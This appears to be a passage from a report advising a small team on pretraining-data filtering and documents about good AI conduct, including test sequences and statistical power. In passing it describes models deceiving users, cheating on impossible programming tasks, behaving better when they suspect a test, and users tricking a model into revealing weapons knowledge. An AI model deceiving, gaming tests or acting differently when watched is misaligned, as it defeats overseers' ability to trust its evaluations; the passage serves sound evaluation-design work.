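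The team should drop the remaining measures. Masking single words would be the best replacement for the document filter if the training program already supports it, but the team should not depend on new code nine weeks before a run. Suppression and removable parameters would also need new code, so they should be dropped too. Rewriting harmful pages would take more than a third of the team's budget. Markers and early persona comments need the consent of too many teams, and deleting all discussion of AI would use up goodwill for little benefit.

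### Measures that interfere with one another

Warning tags and inserted comments mark examples of bad conduct, so they can't be used if a filter has already removed those examples. Labeling a weapons protocol, however, leaves it in the training data, and Chen and colleagues point out that a user might trick the model into revealing it.

To avoid the conflict, the team can choose one treatment for each document based on what makes it harmful. It can delete text that contains dangerous facts and keep text that shows bad conduct, with or without a label. Tice and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for writing about AI, in which developers add good examples, put existing discussion of misalignment into context, and delete only especially harmful material.

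The filter for text on subverting safety measures could also delete the team's own documents. For example, *The Watcher Within*, a story that OpenAI took from Geodesic's collection, is about an AI that monitors another AI's code and chooses honesty over deception. The story uses the phrase "untrusted monitoring", the name of a real technique in which one untrusted model oversees another, so a word list built to catch writing about such techniques would probably flag it. The team should filter the collected text first, add its own documents afterwards, and check by hand that these documents do not explain how a monitor works.

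Replay can undo the filter if the midtraining team takes the replayed text from an unfiltered copy of the collection, because the model may then train on the weapons documents. Someone on another team could easily make this mistake, so the ten people should check which copy the replay program reads.

Drops in benchmark scores can also add up. A filter that takes a point or two off a general knowledge test may be acceptable, and so may documents that take off a few more, but the people responsible for the benchmarks will see the total. The team therefore has to test the measures together. It can do this cheaply by pretraining one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then branching each into a version with the documents and a version without. Comparing the four versions shows what each measure does alone and whether one weakens the other. Testing whether one weakens the other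 is the noisiest comparison because it subtracts one difference from another, and it needs about twice as many test questions per model as a simple comparison.

### A sequence of tests

In the first test, which requires no model training, the team reads samples of what the filter deleted and what it kept. Chen and colleagues looked through flagged documents and found that they matched the information the filter was supposed to remove. Checking flagged documents shows whether the filter deletes harmless text, but not how much dangerous text it misses.

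Reading a random sample of the documents that the filter kept is also less informative than it seems. If the team reads 300 and finds nothing dangerous, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 1% of the kept documents are dangerous (3 ÷ 300). EleutherAI's two-step filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents at a threshold of 0.5, so a filter could miss as many documents as it removed and still produce a clean sample of 300. The team would do better to read documents that the word list flagged and the classifier cleared, where most of the mistakes should be.

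The team should next compare filter settings on small models and train larger ones only for the version it intends to use. The budget would cover about five pairs of models of EleutherAI's size. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100-hours for each model, or a little over three days on 256 chips. Training one pair takes as much compute as training several hundred models with a billion parameters. Three larger pairs would leave two pairs' worth of compute for filtering, post-training, mistakes and tests of the documents. Results at two sizes would also show whether an effect grows or shrinks with model size.

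The company's previous base model is better for testing the documents than any model the team could pretrain itself. Training a copy of a similar size on the documents, along with replayed text, takes about 1% of the team's budget. The post-training afterward costs more, and the team should follow the company's usual recipe as closely as it can afford, including some reinforcement learning.

The tests themselves should move gradually away from the training text, as OpenAI's did. The table gives a sequence for each kind of measure.

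| Distance from the training text | Weapons filter | Documents about good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Multiple-choice questions on the removed subject | Multiple-choice dilemmas like those in the documents |
| Further | Open questions in conversation, in the user's own words | Conversations on other subjects in which the model might lie or do harm |
| Furthest | The same questions with a search tool, and after retraining | Long tasks with tools, in which the model could gain by cheating |

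A company's own records are useful for the middle row. OpenAI built one test from ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. It chose conversations in which models tended to deceive the user when they rewrote the last reply. Outside researchers rarely have such conversations, but a ten-person team at the company might get them by asking.

For the agent tests, OpenAI gave its models programming problems that have no honest solution. Some required an impossible running time or an impossibly short program. Another, adapted from an OpenAI interview question, required such a high score from a prediction program that the model had an incentive to train it on the test data. A model that passes has cheated, so testers don't need to judge its motives. A small team can make such problems by tightening a limit in ordinary ones until it can't be met honestly.

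If a measure has no effect on the nearest test, the team can usually drop it and skip its other tests. The weapons filter will probably fail the furthest tests, but the team should run them anyway so that nobody later overstates what the filter can do.

### How many questions a test needs

Chen and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. A team that wants to detect a fall of this size has to decide how often it will accept a false alarm, conventionally 5% of the time, and how often it wants to notice a real fall, conventionally 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and different questions go to each model, the number of questions per model is:

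n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Here the bracket is 0.223 + 0.213 = 0.437, and the squared difference is 0.029² = 0.000841. The result is about 4,075 questions, more than three times the number in the whole biology section of WMDP.

The number depends mostly on the size of the fall, as other comparisons show.

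| Change to detect | Questions or tasks per model |
|---|---|
| 33.7% to 30.8%, Anthropic's weapons filter | 4,075 |
| 52.8% to 41.2%, EleutherAI's mild filter | 290 |
| 90.5% to 81.0%, Moonshot's hacking test | 210 |
| 34% to 9%, Geodesic's dilemmas after post-training | 40 |
| 2% to 1%, a rare kind of misconduct | 2,300 |

The last row is an invented case, but it matters for misalignment because serious misconduct should be rare in a model fit to release. A developer can afford to test 2,300 conversations, but perhaps not 2,300 long agent tasks. Researchers therefore often test scenarios in which models misbehave frequently, but a drop in misconduct in those scenarios does not show whether rare misconduct also drops.

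The team needs fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the comparison. If these make up 20% of the questions, about 1,900 questions in total are enough to detect the fall Anthropic found. Asking each question in eight formats, as Tice and colleagues did, reduces errors that come from wording, but the eight versions don't count as eight separate questions.

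All of these figures treat the two models as the only ones of interest. The team wants to know about the filter, and two models trained on identical text would also differ a little by chance. Suppose that such models typically vary by one percentage point (a standard deviation), and that the team trains m models of each kind. The uncertainty in the measured difference is then:

√(2 × 0.01² ÷ m + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

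With one model of each kind, the team would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the fall, however many questions it asked. With two of each, it would need about 61,000 questions per model, and with three, about 10,800. The one-point figure is an assumption. Tice and colleagues could not afford to measure the variation in their own models, though they cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly consistent from run to run. A team can estimate this variation by training several small models on the same text.

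Making the effect easier to see is often cheaper than asking more questions. The team could add extra science text to the midtraining data of its trial models, as EleutherAI did, so that the filter has more to remove.

### Results that mislead

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios when it does not suspect a test and in 5% when it does, and it suspects a test in 20% of scenarios. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 17%. If training on documents about AI safety raises the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 11%. The team would measure a reduction of about a third that would not occur in real use.

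OpenAI recommends controlling for this but does not say how. It adds that making misalignment more familiar to a model could also make the model harder to monitor. The ten people could count how often each version's written reasoning mentions a test, and ask each version to sort transcripts into real conversations and tests. If the version trained on the documents sorts them much better, its good results deserve less trust. These checks can miss a model that hides its suspicion of being tested, so real conversations and ordinary-looking tasks are safer test material than invented dramatic scenarios.

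Tests can also resemble the added documents too closely, as Geodesic's quiz questions do. To avoid this, people outside the team should write the final test without having seen the documents or, for a filter, the word list. The team should also use this test only once. If the team tests 100 sets of documents that have no effect, two or three will look significantly better than no documents by chance, and the team will be tempted to choose one of those.

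An honest result can do harm too, if the company uses it to justify spending less on other safety measures. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot's new Kimi model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major hacking benchmark. But a manager who reads only the headline of The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* might conclude that filtering has dealt with the problem and that publishing the weights is safe. O'Brien worries about companies drawing such conclusions, and hopes to write about how well-meant safety research can do more harm than good.

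In a later essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris favours techniques that hold up even if the company using them is not sincerely trying to make them work. He warns that a company's wish to look safe can be wasted on safety theatre, meaning measures that only look protective. By that standard, the filter is better than the documents, because an outsider can inspect a list of deleted text and repeat a knowledge test, but can't easily tell whether the company wrote good documents and then contradicted them in post-training.

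Before running any tests, the team can write down what a pass would mean, so that the results are harder to misuse. For the filter, it might write that the model answers fewer questions about dangerous biology from memory, and that this is no reason to remove a monitor or publish the weights. For the documents, it might repeat Tice and colleagues' warning that their method alone does not make a system robustly safe. The results of the search-tool and retraining tests belong on the same page as the favorable results, so that a manager who quotes one also sees the other.
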